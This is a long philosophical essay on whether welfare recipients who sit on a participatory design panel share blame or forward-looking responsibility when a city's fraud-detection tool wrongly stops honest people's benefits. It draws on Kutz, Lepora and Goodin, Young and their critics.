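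Simons offers a more precise test of when a choice should count as accepting a risk. He considers a skater who notices that a rink has prepared its ice badly but carries on skating. Under the traditional rule, the skater accepted the risk because he preferred skating on bad ice to going home. But the rink owed him a third option, skating on good ice, and he would almost certainly have preferred that. Simons would deny him compensation only if he preferred the bad ice even to good ice, perhaps because he belonged to an extreme sports club and liked it slippery. Simons calls this "full preference" and considers it a close question whether courts should recognise even this narrow defence.

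Ana is in some ways like the extreme skater, since she turned down a milder setting that was available. If she had understood how strict the setting she chose was, and the city's only fault was using it, she would have little to complain about. But she never turned down a caseworker's check, because nobody offered one. To claim that she fully preferred to go without it, the official would have to believe she would have voted against having someone look at her file before her money stopped. Under Simons's test, her vote therefore counts as a decision about the setting, but not about everything else the city did.

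### What a consultation must provide

Scanlon deliberately leaves "favourable conditions" vague, because different dangers call for different protections. Before telling Ana she had accepted the risk, a city would at least have to give her adequate information, real alternatives and the power to refuse, and protect people who lost the vote.

The panel would need to know how often each setting flagged honest people, what happened to them next, and how long it took to correct a mistake. But informing the panel does not replace taking precautions. Simons quotes the American Law Institute's guidance on dangerous products, which requires manufacturers to adopt a reasonable safer design rather than rely on a warning that leaves significant risks. Some users will never see the warning, and others will ignore it. Similarly, if the city could easily afford a caseworker's check, telling the panel that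 there was no check would not be enough.

Real alternatives must include any precaution that the city ought to have taken anyway. Otherwise participants can only choose between versions of the same failure, and their choice doesn't show whether they would have accepted it. Hyams (2019), in *Risk, Responsibility, and Choice*, is sceptical about the general principle that people must bear the results of risky choices only if they had reasonable options. In one example that philosophers use to support the principle, a woman stays in a county with occasional earthquakes because moving would be expensive, and it seems wrong to hold her responsible when an earthquake destroys her home. Hyams examines three explanations of why reasonable options should matter, and argues that none of them works. His challenge is serious for a general theory, but the city, unlike anyone in the earthquake example,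 wrote the list of options itself, so it can hardly treat the absence of an option as evidence that participants didn't want it.

The power to refuse could belong to the panel or to each recipient. Amsterdam's Participation Council knew far more about Smart Check than Ana knew about her city's tool, but it could not stop the trial, so nobody could fairly say its members had accepted it. Approval from a panel with a veto would be stronger evidence of acceptance, but it would not show that each recipient had accepted the risk. The city could come closer to getting each recipient's acceptance by letting recipients ask for a caseworker to assess them without the tool. Each person's exposure would then depend on her own decision, as it did for Curious. But if asking for a caseworker delayed payments by a month, a recipient with no savings would face much the same choice as Lamson.

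People who lose the vote need protection because they did not choose the result. Ben may have to accept that the panel followed a fair procedure and that the city can use the stricter setting, but he does not have to accept losing money he is entitled to. The city would owe him, and everyone who was never consulted, a warning before it stopped payments, a prompt review by a person, and repayment if it made a mistake.

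Ana should have the same protection. If the city had met all these conditions and she had still chosen the stricter setting, she would have much weaker grounds to complain that a false alarm happened. She could still demand her missing benefits, because her right to them comes from the welfare rules, not from her vote.

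## When participants hold real power

Ana's best defence is that she had little information and even less control. A participant who had all the figures and the power to act on them could not use that defence, and supporters of participatory design want more participants to have that information and power. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's Scandinavian origins as a tradition that regards workers as actors with their own knowledge, skills and agency, rather than as mere factors in production. The paper calls participatory design an act of empowerment, but some of the participants it empowers will use their power badly.

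### Why power should bring responsibility

A binding vote lets recipients make decisions that affect other people. Councillors and engineers can be blamed when they make such decisions carelessly. Insisting that recipients can never be at fault treats them as less than full adults, because it takes their decisions seriously only until something goes wrong.

If participants with real power could not be blamed for bad decisions, it would also be hard to explain why they deserve credit for good ones. Suppose the panel insists on a warning letter, and the letter saves fifty people from losing their payments. The members could fairly take some credit, because they understood the problem and had the power to fix it. For the same reason, they would be open to blame if they had refused the letter to save on postage.

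Carla would lose the most if participants were exempt from blame. A panel with real power can hurt her as badly as the city can. If its members cannot wrong her no matter how they vote, she has no grounds to demand that they read the papers or consider people who aren't on the panel.

Under this argument, participants are responsible only for what they had the power to decide, so even a panel with a binding vote would not be responsible for the lack of a caseworker's check.

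The opposite worry is that institutions will share power to shift blame. A city that has to cut its fraud office could ask recipients which neighbourhood should lose its human reviewers, then tell that neighbourhood's angry residents that the community had decided. The recipients would have real power over who lost out but no say in whether to make the cut. Employers may have a similar motive. Elmqvist and colleagues, citing early Norwegian work by Nygaard and Bergo, observe that workers resisted change less when they had influence over how it happened. Perhaps their influence improved the changes, but an employer can also benefit if workers feel unable to complain about a system they helped introduce.

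Both sides can be right, because panel members who choose recklessly become blameworthy without making the officials any less so. If the city binds itself to follow the vote, however, the officials no longer choose the setting. They answer instead for handing over the decision, for whom they gave it to, and for what protection they left in place for everyone else. If they hand over an unpopular choice but keep the budget, the test results and the right to overrule the panel, they have given away very little power.

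### Kutz on joint action

The philosopher Christopher Kutz offers a reason to hold participants responsible even if their own votes changed nothing. Under his Complicity Principle, people who intentionally take part in the wrong others do, or the harm others cause, are accountable for what those others do. They are accountable for what the group does together, "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Pauer-Studer, 2018, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*).

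The principle relies on what Kutz calls a participatory intention, a person's intention to do her part in something a group is doing. If one friend buys wine and another buys cheese for a picnic, neither purchase is a picnic, but the picnic explains why each friend went shopping. Each is the "exclusive author" of a purchase and can say "I did it", while both are "inclusive authors" of the picnic and can say "We did it".

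Kutz's best-known example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post about a discussion of his book, about 8,000 crewmen flew in 1,000 planes, and the firestorm probably killed 35,000 civilians. Just as many would have died if one plane had not flown, so every crewman could truthfully say he had made no difference. The post argues that nobody should accuse an individual crewman of homicide, but that he has a lasting moral connection to the deaths that someone at home in Iowa lacks. On this view, he ought to feel regret and examine what he did, and there would be something wrong with him if he didn't care.

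In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz (2007) applies the idea to criminal law. Someone who gives a burglar a second set of tools, in case the first breaks, can be an accomplice even if the spare tools stay in the bag. Kutz's main concern is the American government lawyers who wrote memoranda defending abusive interrogation after 2001. Much of the abuse would probably have happened without them, but he still considers them tainted by it. The legal philosopher John Gardner insists that accomplices do make a difference to the wrongs they assist. Kutz replies that their help only needs to be something that might have made a difference.

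On this view, Ana can't excuse herself by pointing out that the stricter setting would have passed without her. But "accountable" means more here than having a duty to explain oneself. As the Dresden case shows, a person can be accountable in a way that calls for regret without being fully guilty of the result.

Whether Ben took part depends on how the joint act is described. If the act was choosing a setting by majority vote, he took part and could say "We chose". If it was imposing the stricter setting, he tried to prevent it. Pauer-Studer points out that an action can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another, and that people who fear blame tend to choose a flattering description. An official who wants to spread the blame will instead prefer a description broad enough to include all ten members.

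Kutz tries to settle such disputes by asking which description makes sense of what the person did. He imagines Miriam, a pacifist who works in a university laboratory on technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She protests, "I only work in the lab", but Kutz thinks her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. Pauer-Studer objects that he relies too much on psychology, because some people can deceive themselves about their work without strain. She would instead ask whether a person's account of her role is coherent, given the rules and aims of the institution she serves.

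Ben's account passes both tests. His vote makes sense only as an attempt to stop the stricter setting, and a panel that takes votes must expect some members to vote no. Ana would have more trouble defending "I only voted", which sounds rather like Miriam's excuse. But Miriam goes to work every day knowing who pays for the research and why, whereas Ana attended some meetings about catching fraud and accepted, without learning how many, that some honest people would suffer for it. Ana probably owes Carla some regret and a serious answer about why she voted yes. The official owes Carla nothing on Ana's behalf, since he cannot apologise for her.

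Kutz's principle applies less easily to people who help without joining in. In an example from his book *Complicity* (2000), two robbers recruit a driver who knows he is taking part in a robbery. They buy a shotgun from a dealer who carelessly fails to check the buyer's police record. The driver belongs to the group, but it is much less clear that the dealer does, even though his carelessness made the robbery possible.

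### Lepora and Goodin on contributing to a wrong

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin think that Kutz blurs the difference between participating and contributing. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to his troop's project without joining the troop. On their broader account, a person can likewise be complicit in a wrong without taking part in a joint action or wanting the wrong to succeed. She only has to contribute voluntarily and know, or be culpable for not knowing, that she is contributing and that the other person's act is wrong. She then has "a case to answer", though she may have a perfectly good answer.

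How much blame she deserves depends on four factors, which Lepora and Goodin express as a function:

blameworthiness for complicity = *f*(badness of the main wrong, responsibility for the contributing act, extent of the contribution, extent of shared purpose)

The responsibility factor covers whether she acted voluntarily and what she knew, or could and should have found out. If she fails any of these conditions, she bears no blame for complicity. The extent of her contribution depends partly on how essential it was, how close it came to the harm, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether she helped make the plan or merely followed it.

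An online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, expresses the function as (R × B × C) + (R × S), where R is responsibility, B is badness, C is contribution and S is shared purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint scores zero because R is zero. But the formula does not multiply S by B, so sharing a petty thief's purpose could add as much blame as sharing a murderer's, unless the scale for S already accounts for how bad the purpose is. The general function avoids this problem because it lists the factors without specifying how they combine.

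The badness of an act is also separate from the blame a person deserves for it. In one of Lepora and Goodin's examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots her. Jim's act is worse, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress.

Complicity means contributing to somebody else's wrong, so a city official who calls Ana complicit is admitting that the city did something wrong. If the city wronged honest people by stopping their payments, it is the main wrongdoer and Ana is at most an accomplice.

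He could avoid the admission by claiming that the panel made the decision and the city only carried it out. That would be plausible only if the panel had real power, and then its members would no longer be accomplices. *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Lepora and Goodin's short summary of their book, describes people who commit a wrong together as "co-principals", each of whom bears full responsibility, shared with the others. A panel with the power to decide may therefore bear much more responsibility than one that only advises.

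Shared purpose matters less in the benefits example than in many of Lepora and Goodin's cases, which involve soldiers, torturers and militias. The city and the developer are at fault for doing so little to protect honest people, not for wanting to catch fraud. A participant who shares that aim does nothing wrong by sharing it, and how much blame she deserves will depend mainly on what she knew and what she contributed.

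### Joining to limit the damage

Suppose Ben thinks the whole tool is wrong but is sure the city will use it anyway, so he joins the panel to argue for the milder setting. He does not share the developer's purpose for the tool. He could still be contributing to it, because his presence allows the city to say it consulted its critics.

Lepora and Goodin examine a much worse version of this problem. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, more than two million people fled, many of them to camps in neighbouring countries. The militias that had carried out the genocide controlled the camps, used the refugees as human shields, and diverted aid. Diverting aid was easy because the United Nations refugee agency had asked camp leaders to list the people who would receive food. Aid organisations hated what the militias were doing, but they knew, or should have known, that their supplies and recognition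 strengthened the militias.

Lepora and Goodin conclude that the aid organisations were complicit but did not necessarily act wrongly. They think medical help was justified at the height of a cholera epidemic, for instance, because it did so much good. Where aid would do more harm through the militias than good for the refugees, they think the organisations should have stayed out. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review of the book, mentions their example of Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting more than a thousand Jews. *Virtuous accomplices in international criminal law* argues that courts should accept necessity as a defence for humanitarian workers who risk prosecution for aiding crimes.

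The reviewer expects some readers to find this approach too concerned with consequences. They might tell Ben to stay away from anything he considers wrong. That would keep his conscience clear, but other people could lose their payments if his arguments might have persuaded the panel to choose the milder setting. He should probably join if he has a reasonable chance of winning, and leave if the city only wants his name on the attendance list. In the meantime, he can ask the city to record his objections to the tool as well as his vote.

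Anyone can later claim to have joined for good reasons, so it matters what they did once they joined. Ben's vote fits that claim, but Ana's fits it only if she had reason to think the stricter setting would do less damage, such as a threat by the city to cut everyone's benefits if fraud did not fall.

### Outvoting the engineers

Suppose the ten recipients vote together with three engineers, and the city has promised to adopt whatever they choose. The engineers show everyone the test results. The milder setting would wrongly stop payments to 10 honest people a year, and the stricter one to 60. The engineers recommend the milder setting, but Ana and seven other recipients vote for the stricter one and win 8 to 5.

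These eight had both knowledge and control, so whether they were at fault depends largely on their reasons. If the money saved from fraud would prevent a cut in everybody's benefits, and the city had promised to correct mistakes within two days, their choice might have been defensible, even if others would have chosen differently. But if they voted yes because they were tired of being lectured by engineers, they risked the rent of fifty more people a year for a bad reason and deserve blame for it.

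Each of them may also be blameworthy for more than her own vote. In *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, Collins and de Haan argue that people in a harmful group can be blameworthy for one another's contributions, and that shared intentions, mutual influence and common knowledge each widen the range of contributions a person can be blamed for. Eight people who studied the same figures, persuaded one another and agreed to vote together meet all three conditions. Members of the original panel, who never saw the figures, had much less common knowledge. Collins and de Haan distinguish this range from the degree of blame a person deserves, which they think is mostly within her own control. They also stress the role of luck, which is relevant here because Ana did not choose the people she served with.

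Losing the vote does not fully excuse the engineers, because they built the stricter setting knowing what it would do, and they could have refused or taken their warning to the elected council. The city was free to let a panel choose between two acceptable settings, but if one of them would seriously wrong fifty more people a year, officials should not have put it on the ballot. Their promise to obey the result makes that mistake worse.

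The tool might flag both Ana and Carla. Ana may have been unwise to accept a danger to herself when she voted, but she wronged nobody by doing so. Carla accepted nothing, so Ana could have wronged her by voting recklessly. Even if she did, the official cannot use that wrong as a reason for keeping Ana's money.

Lepora and Goodin separate these harms less carefully when they discuss the refugees in the camps. They would hesitate to blame refugees for complicity in being used as human shields if the militias would almost certainly have killed them for rebelling, but would blame them much more readily if they could have left without sacrifice or risk. But a refugee who stayed when she could safely have left would have endangered herself, which is hardly a wrong to anyone else, and would also have helped to protect killers from punishment, for which others could blame her.

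### Harming people outside the panel

In another version of the example, Ana learns that the tool often flags people who work irregular hours, as she does. She proposes that it ignore working hours and instead add points for living in shared housing. Nobody on the panel lives in shared housing, but Carla does. The engineers warn that the change will produce just as many false alarms, and that most will now fall on people like Carla. Ana says she accepts that, and the panel adopts her proposal.

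Ana is clearly at fault. She acted freely, knew what would happen, and made the plan herself instead of going along with someone else's. The engineers and the city are also to blame, because they acted after her and could have rejected the proposal. Ana only wanted to protect herself, not to hurt Carla, but under Lepora and Goodin's account a person can deserve blame without sharing a harmful purpose.

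A general exemption for participants would be most mistaken in this case. Recipients have different jobs, homes and histories, and a panel can protect some of them while harming others. When the official says that "recipients" chose a rule, he hides that some recipients chose it for others.

Pressure from the city could partly excuse Ana. Suppose officials had told the panel that the city could not reduce false alarms, and that people with irregular hours would keep getting them unless the panel chose another group to get them instead. Her position would then be a little like Jim's. She would still deserve some blame, because a threat to someone's benefits is far less serious than a threat to kill his wife. But the city would deserve more blame than she did for making recipients compete to avoid its mistakes.

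### Speaking for people who never chose you

Suppose the city replaces the panel with one man, Dan, who used to receive benefits and now gets 200 euros a meeting to represent the city's recipients. None of them chose him, and Carla has never heard of him. He votes for the stricter setting, and the minutes record that the recipients' representative agreed.

Dan's vote does not make Carla responsible for anything. She did not intend to take part in a joint act, which Kutz requires, or knowingly contribute to one, which Lepora and Goodin require. Receiving benefits did not by itself connect her to Dan's decision either. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* suggests that people who buy stock in a company whose negligence kills someone have a moral problem even if they had no reason to know about it, because they chose to join. That seems harsh on small shareholders, but even this standard would not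 apply to Carla, who claimed benefits because she needed the money and never joined anything that Dan could speak for.

Dan may be more at fault than Ana was in the original case. Lepora and Goodin point out that special duties increase blame. If nobody rescues a drowning swimmer at a crowded beach, every competent swimmer may be to blame, but the lifeguard on duty is more to blame. When Dan accepted the title of representative, he took on a duty to find out what recipients wanted and what the setting would do to them. If he asked nobody, he can't defend himself by saying he only gave a personal opinion. That excuse is incoherent under Pauer-Studer's test, because a representative's job is to speak for other people.

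The city can reasonably pay the participant, because without payment only people who could afford to lose an evening's wages might attend. But the city also appoints him and can presumably replace him if he becomes difficult, so it should not present his agreement as the community's.

An election would improve matters without transferring all of Dan's responsibility to the people he represents. Recipients who voted for him would have authorised him to speak for them, but they would not have approved everything he might accept. Carla might have voted for someone else, but the election would still give her a way to question Dan and remove him.

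### The unions behind the Scandinavian projects

Workers in the early Scandinavian projects had representatives whose power did not come from the employer. Pandey and Saxena give the example of UTOPIA, which led to a legal agreement backed by the authority of trade unions. In their account, participation meant something because the union was independent of the employer and could hold it to account. The official in the benefits example instead uses participation to demand answers from recipients.

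Independent backing also gave workers somewhere to take their disagreements. Elmqvist and colleagues note that workplaces are full of conflicts that design cannot solve, and that design work has to connect with wider political and organisational processes. A union could object to a system in negotiations while its members helped improve the screens. Ben had no such organisation behind him, so he could object only by voting for the other setting.

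An agreement between a union and an employer can help show who should answer for what. If the union accepts a new planning system on condition that managers do not use it to speed up the work, and managers do so anyway, the workers' part in designing it does not excuse the managers. If talks fail and the employer goes ahead alone, as Swedish law allowed after 1977, the decision is plainly the employer's. The union would have to answer to its members for the terms it did accept. It could also be at fault towards other people, for instance if it protected its members by agreeing to a system that made life worse for temporary staff. A union's independence makes it harder for management to use the union as an excuse, but it also leaves the union with real power over people like Carla.

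Welfare recipients rarely have anything as strong as a union, but a city could recognise an organisation they had formed and let it choose the panel. The organisation would need money for its own technical adviser, and the city would have to sign a record of what the recipients had accepted and on what conditions. Independence would not be enough if the organisation could only advise on the decision, as Oakland's volunteer commission found. Suppose the record showed that recipients had accepted the stricter setting only if a caseworker checked every file before payments stopped. If the city then dropped the check to save money, and the official told Ana that recipients had chosen the setting themselves, she could produce the agreement.

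## Whether harmed people have a responsibility to help put things right

With that agreement, Ana could go to a council hearing and help other recipients get the caseworker's check reinstated. Or she could collect the money the city owes her and go home, while the tool keeps stopping honest people's payments. Whether she owes those people her help is a question of forward-looking responsibility, not blame.

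The political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, argues that victims of injustice often share a responsibility to help put things right. This is awkward for anyone defending Ana, because the official could use Young's argument to claim that recipients share responsibility for the tool. He might be right in Young's sense while most of his listeners took him to be blaming the recipients.

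### Young's social connection model

Young starts from the campaign against sweatshops. Activists stood outside clothes shops with leaflets, telling shoppers to take responsibility for factories on the other side of the world. Many shoppers found this absurd, since the owners and managers were the ones mistreating the workers. Young agrees that the shoppers were not to blame, but she doesn't think they could deny any connection to the factories.

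In one supply chain Young describes, the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which passed the order to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, which spread the work among small factories and home workers. Each firm could say that the one above it demanded low prices and that a competitor would undercut it. Young calls the outcome structural injustice, in which many people pursue their own aims, mostly within accepted rules, and together expose large groups to domination or deprivation while others gain.

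Young's "liability model" is the usual practice of finding someone who caused a harm voluntarily and knowingly, so that others can blame them, punish them or make them pay compensation. She uses "liability" broadly, for blame as well as legal duties to compensate. She wants to keep this model and thinks factory owners who break labour law should be punished. But she expects two new sweatshops to open for each one that closes, so she doesn't think punishing owners will end the injustice.

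She therefore adds the "social connection model", under which everyone whose actions contribute to the processes that produce an injustice shares a responsibility to change them. Finding one person guilty does not release the others. She also uses the model to question habits and rules that are treated as normal under the liability model. The responsibility is mainly forward-looking, because the injustice is still going on. Each person bears it personally but can meet it only by acting with others. One shopper's boycott would not improve conditions in any factory, so the shopper has to persuade people, organise and put pressure on governments and firms.

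In the benefits example, the liability model covers the engineers who withheld the error rates and the officials who let payments stop before anyone had read the files. Young would also ask why the city considers it normal to leave recipients without money while it checks whether they are honest. That practice could continue even if the city dismissed every official who was at fault.

The duty is not equal for everyone. In *Responsibility for Justice*, a book that appeared in 2011 after her death, Young named four considerations for deciding what each person should do. Guljar (2026), in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, defends her model and explains them:

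- Power is the ability to influence the processes that cause the injustice. The city has far more of it than Ana, since it can change the setting whenever it likes.
- Privilege means benefiting from the injustice. A taxpayer whose bill falls because the tool stops payments is privileged in this sense, even if she has never heard of the tool.
- Interest is a person's stake in ending the injustice. Ana, Ben and Carla have a large one.
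- Collective ability is access to organisations through which people can act together, such as a union. Three recipients with separate complaints have very little.

These considerations can conflict. People with power often have an interest in keeping things as they are, and Young expected those who suffer from the injustice to challenge the powerful in public.

### Why victims share the duty

Young gives two main reasons for including sweatshop workers. They have the strongest interest in better conditions, and they have knowledge and relationships with one another that outsiders lack. She cites research which found that monitoring schemes run by employers often failed or did harm when workers weren't meaningfully involved. In her later book, she warns that well-meaning outsiders "may inadvertently harm them in a different way". For example, a reformer who had never claimed benefits might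 persuade the city to make surprise home visits instead of stopping payments, which recipients could find worse.

She adds a condition that the official would probably leave out. Where organising is dangerous, workers can meet their responsibility only if other people publicise their grievances, put pressure on whoever is blocking them and give them material help. So if Ana shares the duty, better-placed people also owe her support.

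Young denies that this blames the victim. People who blame victims under the liability model usually do so to excuse somebody else, but under her model one person's share of the duty does not reduce anyone else's. Lin similarly argues in *Sexual Violence and Two Types of Moral Wrongs* that recognising a structural wrong in sexual violence does not reduce the responsibility of individual perpetrators.

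Some critics doubt that we need a second model of responsibility alongside liability. Barry and Ferracioli (2013), in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, point out that many people can be liable at once. A clothing company that keeps demanding lower costs can be liable along with the factory owner who cuts corners to meet them. Barry and Ferracioli would hold people liable for the burdens of reform if those people help sustain unjust rules and could, without great sacrifice, learn about better ones and act. That test would excuse many victims, because acting would require too great a sacrifice from them.

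Barry and Ferracioli also think Young finds structural injustice in cases where somebody did something wrong. Her main example in the book is Sandy, an invented single mother who comes close to homelessness although no landlord or employer has mistreated her. They reply that political leaders made bad decisions about housing and can be held responsible for them. The same objection applies to the benefits tool, because engineers and officials made decisions that an investigator could trace. A discussion of what Ana owes other recipients should not precede or replace that investigation.

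### Whether victim-blaming comes back

It is strange to say that people have a duty but can't be blamed for neglecting it. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued in her foreword to Young's book that someone who has a responsibility to act and lets the time for acting pass is guilty of not having acted. Barry and Ferracioli add that a model without blame excuses people who do nothing, so they have little incentive to start. They have consumers, executives and governments in mind, but if failing to act is blameworthy, victims who fail to act may be blameworthy too.

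Cesarano (2023), in *Patriarchal Bargains and Responsibility for Structural Injustice*, discusses this problem using the case of women who go along with sexist norms to protect themselves. One of her examples is Shreya, a Black lawyer who gives in to her colleagues' racist and sexist demands because refusing would make the office intolerable and endanger her career. Cesarano thinks Shreya can meet her responsibility by putting off open resistance until she is more secure. In the meantime, she could do something less risky, such as joining a group that draws attention to women's working conditions. The difficulty arises if Shreya later reaches a powerful position, has little to fear, and still does nothing.

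Cesarano considers two replies. One comes from the philosopher Robin Zheng, who follows Young in separating criticism from blame. Criticising Shreya means telling her that she has not done her part, without treating her as morally worse than anyone else. Cesarano doubts that people can separate the two in practice, and she is surely right about a public hearing, where a councillor's mild criticism of recipients could make headlines the same day.

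Her other reply is that blaming a victim is not always "victim-blaming", which in the objectionable sense means claiming that the victim helped cause the harm or made it worse. Shreya's critics would claim neither. They would blame her for failing in a duty fully adjusted to her position and to the sacrifices acting would require. Cesarano leaves the objection open and worries that this reply changes Young's theory too much, since Young wanted to separate responsibility from blame.

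The second reply still seems better, at least for judging Ana. In *The Victim's Perspective*, Leventi (2025) describes victim-blaming as blame that falls on the victim instead of the wrongdoer. The official does this when he answers complaints about the tool by mentioning the panel's vote. If Carla says to Ana, "You knew they never showed you the figures, and you kept quiet," she does not reduce the city's blame.

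Guljar defends Young's original position against Nussbaum, arguing that guilt and shame often make people defensive, and that the campaign against sweatshops succeeded by organising pressure on powerful companies, without making every shopper feel guilty. Guljar then proposes "transformative sanctions" to change the structure, such as court orders to change a harmful practice or bans on executives holding office. They are appropriate only if the target has the power to change the structure and benefits from it, the people affected want the sanction, and it would help those people act together. Such a sanction would not be appropriate for Ana, because she has no power over the tool.

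This protects victims from punishment, but it doesn't settle whether a victim who could easily help but refuses is at fault. It also reintroduces some blame. In Guljar's example of a polluting company, the executives who face disqualification are those who knowingly maintained harmful practices, and the same people would be held responsible under the liability model.

### People who cannot act

Some victims can do almost nothing about their situation. In *Political Justice and the Capability for Responsibility*, Kamishima (2019) discusses a case from Osaka in which two children died after their mother abandoned them. A brothel owner had exploited the mother, whom Kamishima calls Sanae, and Kamishima thinks this overpowered her ability to take decent care of the children. Kamishima argues that people in such a position may lack the "capability for responsibility", and that Young's model can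 be accused of victim-blaming if it ignores this. Sanae's case is harder than Ana's because her children were victims too, and her inability to fight an unjust society does not settle how far she was to blame for their deaths.

Kamishima thinks people develop this capability by examining their own lives through collective action. That is hard for someone as isolated as Sanae, but Kamishima recalls a small example of how another person can help. When Young visited Japan in 2004, Kamishima was a graduate student and the only Japanese woman at a reception. She was pouring beer for some of the men when Young took her aside and said, "Don't pour beer for the men, they will expect more." Kamishima was astonished, but she credits the remark with helping her look critically at social structures. Before then, she could hardly have had a duty to resist a custom she had not noticed. Carla is in much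 the same position if nobody has told her that a tool scored her file.

In *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, Gunnemyr (2020) uses such cases to argue that taking part in an unjust process is not enough to give someone a duty to change it. The philosopher Carol Gould had already objected that Young comes close to blaming victims. Gunnemyr considers three replies Young could make: people may choose how, and perhaps when, to meet their responsibility; victims can often do more than outsiders assume; and failing to act warrants criticism rather than blame. He accepts that some victims can do a lot, as when a union campaign in Cambodia improved conditions for garment workers. But he thinks none of these replies works for teenage girls whom brothels in Thailand hold in debt bondage and sometimes lock up. They may never have a chance to act, and criticising them would be as misplaced as blaming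 them.

Gunnemyr suggests two revisions. The first is that people who have no reasonable opportunity to act have no duty to do so, which exempts the girls. The second is that other people do have a duty, but stronger duties can outweigh it. A garment worker might be able to join a union and survive the consequences herself, but lose wages that her family needs. Gunnemyr would say that she has a reason to join but a stronger reason not to, so she does nothing wrong by staying out.

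### Whether taking part is the right test

Gunnemyr also argues that people can have a duty to end an injustice even if they take no part in it. People who campaign against the trade in rhino horn do not usually buy it, yet they don't seem wrong to think they ought to protest. The philosopher Maeve McKeown has tried to rescue Young's model by counting everyone in the global economy as a participant in all of its injustices. In reply, Gunnemyr imagines scientists in a self-sufficient community outside that economy who invent something that would greatly help garment workers, with little burden on anyone. They would surely have some duty to share it.

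He also finds a tension in Young's own account. The four considerations all concern what a person is able to do, so ability largely determines how much they owe. It would be odd, then, if ability had no bearing on whether they owe anything.

Gunnemyr concludes that taking part seems to create the duty only because participants usually meet some more basic condition. They helped cause the injustice, are to blame for it, benefit from it, can do something about it, or have ties to the people it harms. This is an improvement for cases like Carla's, because nobody has to decide whether an old case file in the training data made her a participant. A retired statistician in another city, who has no connection with the tool but could explain its error rates to the council in one evening, may have a stronger duty to help than Carla does.

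The duty is harder to measure if it has five possible sources, and Barry and Ferracioli already found Young's account too vague. Guljar replies that no formula could tell each person what to do about a structural injustice, and that the four considerations guide judgement instead. For example, a shopper may see that she has little power alone but belongs to a union, that she gains from low prices, and that the workers have the most at stake. She may then decide to support a campaign the workers lead. The considerations are useful to someone who wants to help, but much less useful for deciding whether Ana has done enough. Anyone who accuses her of doing too little should bear this uncertainty in mind.

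### Sharing responsibility for AI

In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) extends this way of thinking to AI. She combines Young's model with the work of the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that people who can reason with one another share a responsibility that comes before any particular role. They have to discover problems, discuss them and make sure somebody takes on solving them. For Buddeberg, being responsible includes being ready to justify one's actions to the people they affect. On her account, citizens share a duty, both as users and as members of the political public, to examine how companies and governments develop and use AI, to expose injustices, and to question the rules themselves, including whether anyone should build certain systems at all.

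Buddeberg's clearest examples of victims are people who help to make AI systems. She draws on *Feeding the Machine*, a 2024 study by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, which describes workers who label data on short contracts, for very long hours, at or below subsistence pay. Sloane and colleagues would count this labour as participation, so the workers both contribute to the systems and suffer from the way companies produce them. Buddeberg thinks they should be central to any resistance, because they know the injustice at first hand. Like Young, she thinks they can succeed only together and with support from others, for example through transnational unions. She is not optimistic about their chances against companies that also influence public debate, but she denies that the duty to fight injustice depends mainly on the likelihood of winning.

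In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue that moralising about individual use of AI deflects responsibility from companies and governments. Their opinion article begins with fans who attacked Taylor Swift over the alleged use of AI in a music video. Commentators also urge people to save energy by being less polite to chatbots, while companies build larger models. OpenAI tells ChatGPT's users to check important information, which leaves them to catch errors in answers that sound confident. Maitra and colleagues cite research on climate debates in which stories about personal choices crowded out stories about political change, because public attention is limited.

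They do not excuse everything users do, and they think courts have rightly penalised lawyers who cited false information from AI. They also value people who decide together to use AI less. But they object to expecting individuals to show restraint when companies and governments could act. The remedies they want include compensation, product recalls and new laws.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Buddeberg asks people to act as citizens, not to feel guilty about each question they ask a chatbot, and somebody has to demand the laws that Maitra and colleagues want. But their warning applies to how others could use her idea. A company could say "we all share responsibility for AI" to avoid discussing its own conduct, just as the city could say "recipients chose this setting themselves."

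Appeals for public help work better when they name the organisation that has to change. Barry and Ferracioli observe that activists mobilised ordinary shoppers partly by blaming companies such as Nike, so blaming a firm and asking the public for help can work together. A campaign about the benefits tool could similarly ask residents to write to the council and demand the error rates. If a leaflet instead said that everyone in the city must reflect on fairness, officials could do so without changing anything.

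### What Ana, Ben and Carla could owe

Reporting the harm is the least demanding way for them to help. All three would complain anyway to get their money back, and their complaints could help strangers if the city recorded their cases as false alarms. Carla can do this without knowing that the tool exists, because she only has to tell the benefits office that it stopped her payments and that she had done nothing wrong.

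Ana and Ben can also testify that the engineers never showed the panel any error rates, which Carla can't do because she wasn't there. This knowledge gives them a stronger duty to help than Carla has. Ana's vote perhaps adds a little to her duty, because she helped bring about the setting that is hurting people. Testifying would be harder for Ana than for Ben, since she would have to admit that she voted yes.

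Both still depend on the office they would be accusing. Leventi discusses moral protest as an alternative to blame for victims who cannot leave a harmful relationship, and a public statement that the city has treated recipients wrongly could be a protest of this kind. But if the office might punish them for making it, they have a good reason to stay silent.

Organising takes the most time and depends on what other people do. Ben might start a recipients' group if he has free evenings and a place to meet. If Ana is looking after a sick parent, signing the group's letter may be all anyone can reasonably ask of her. Young's point about support matters most here, because a lawyer or an existing union could take on work that would exhaust three people who are short of money.

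Refusing to help is sometimes wrong. Suppose Ana has received her missing benefits, and a lawyer for a hundred people who are still waiting asks her for a one-page statement. The statement would take an hour to write, and the lawyer can keep her name secret. If Ana refuses only because she is embarrassed about her vote, she lets those people down, and they could fairly resent it. If she refuses because she would lose a shift's wages and miss the rent, she does nothing wrong. The lawyer could remove that obstacle by offering to visit her at home.

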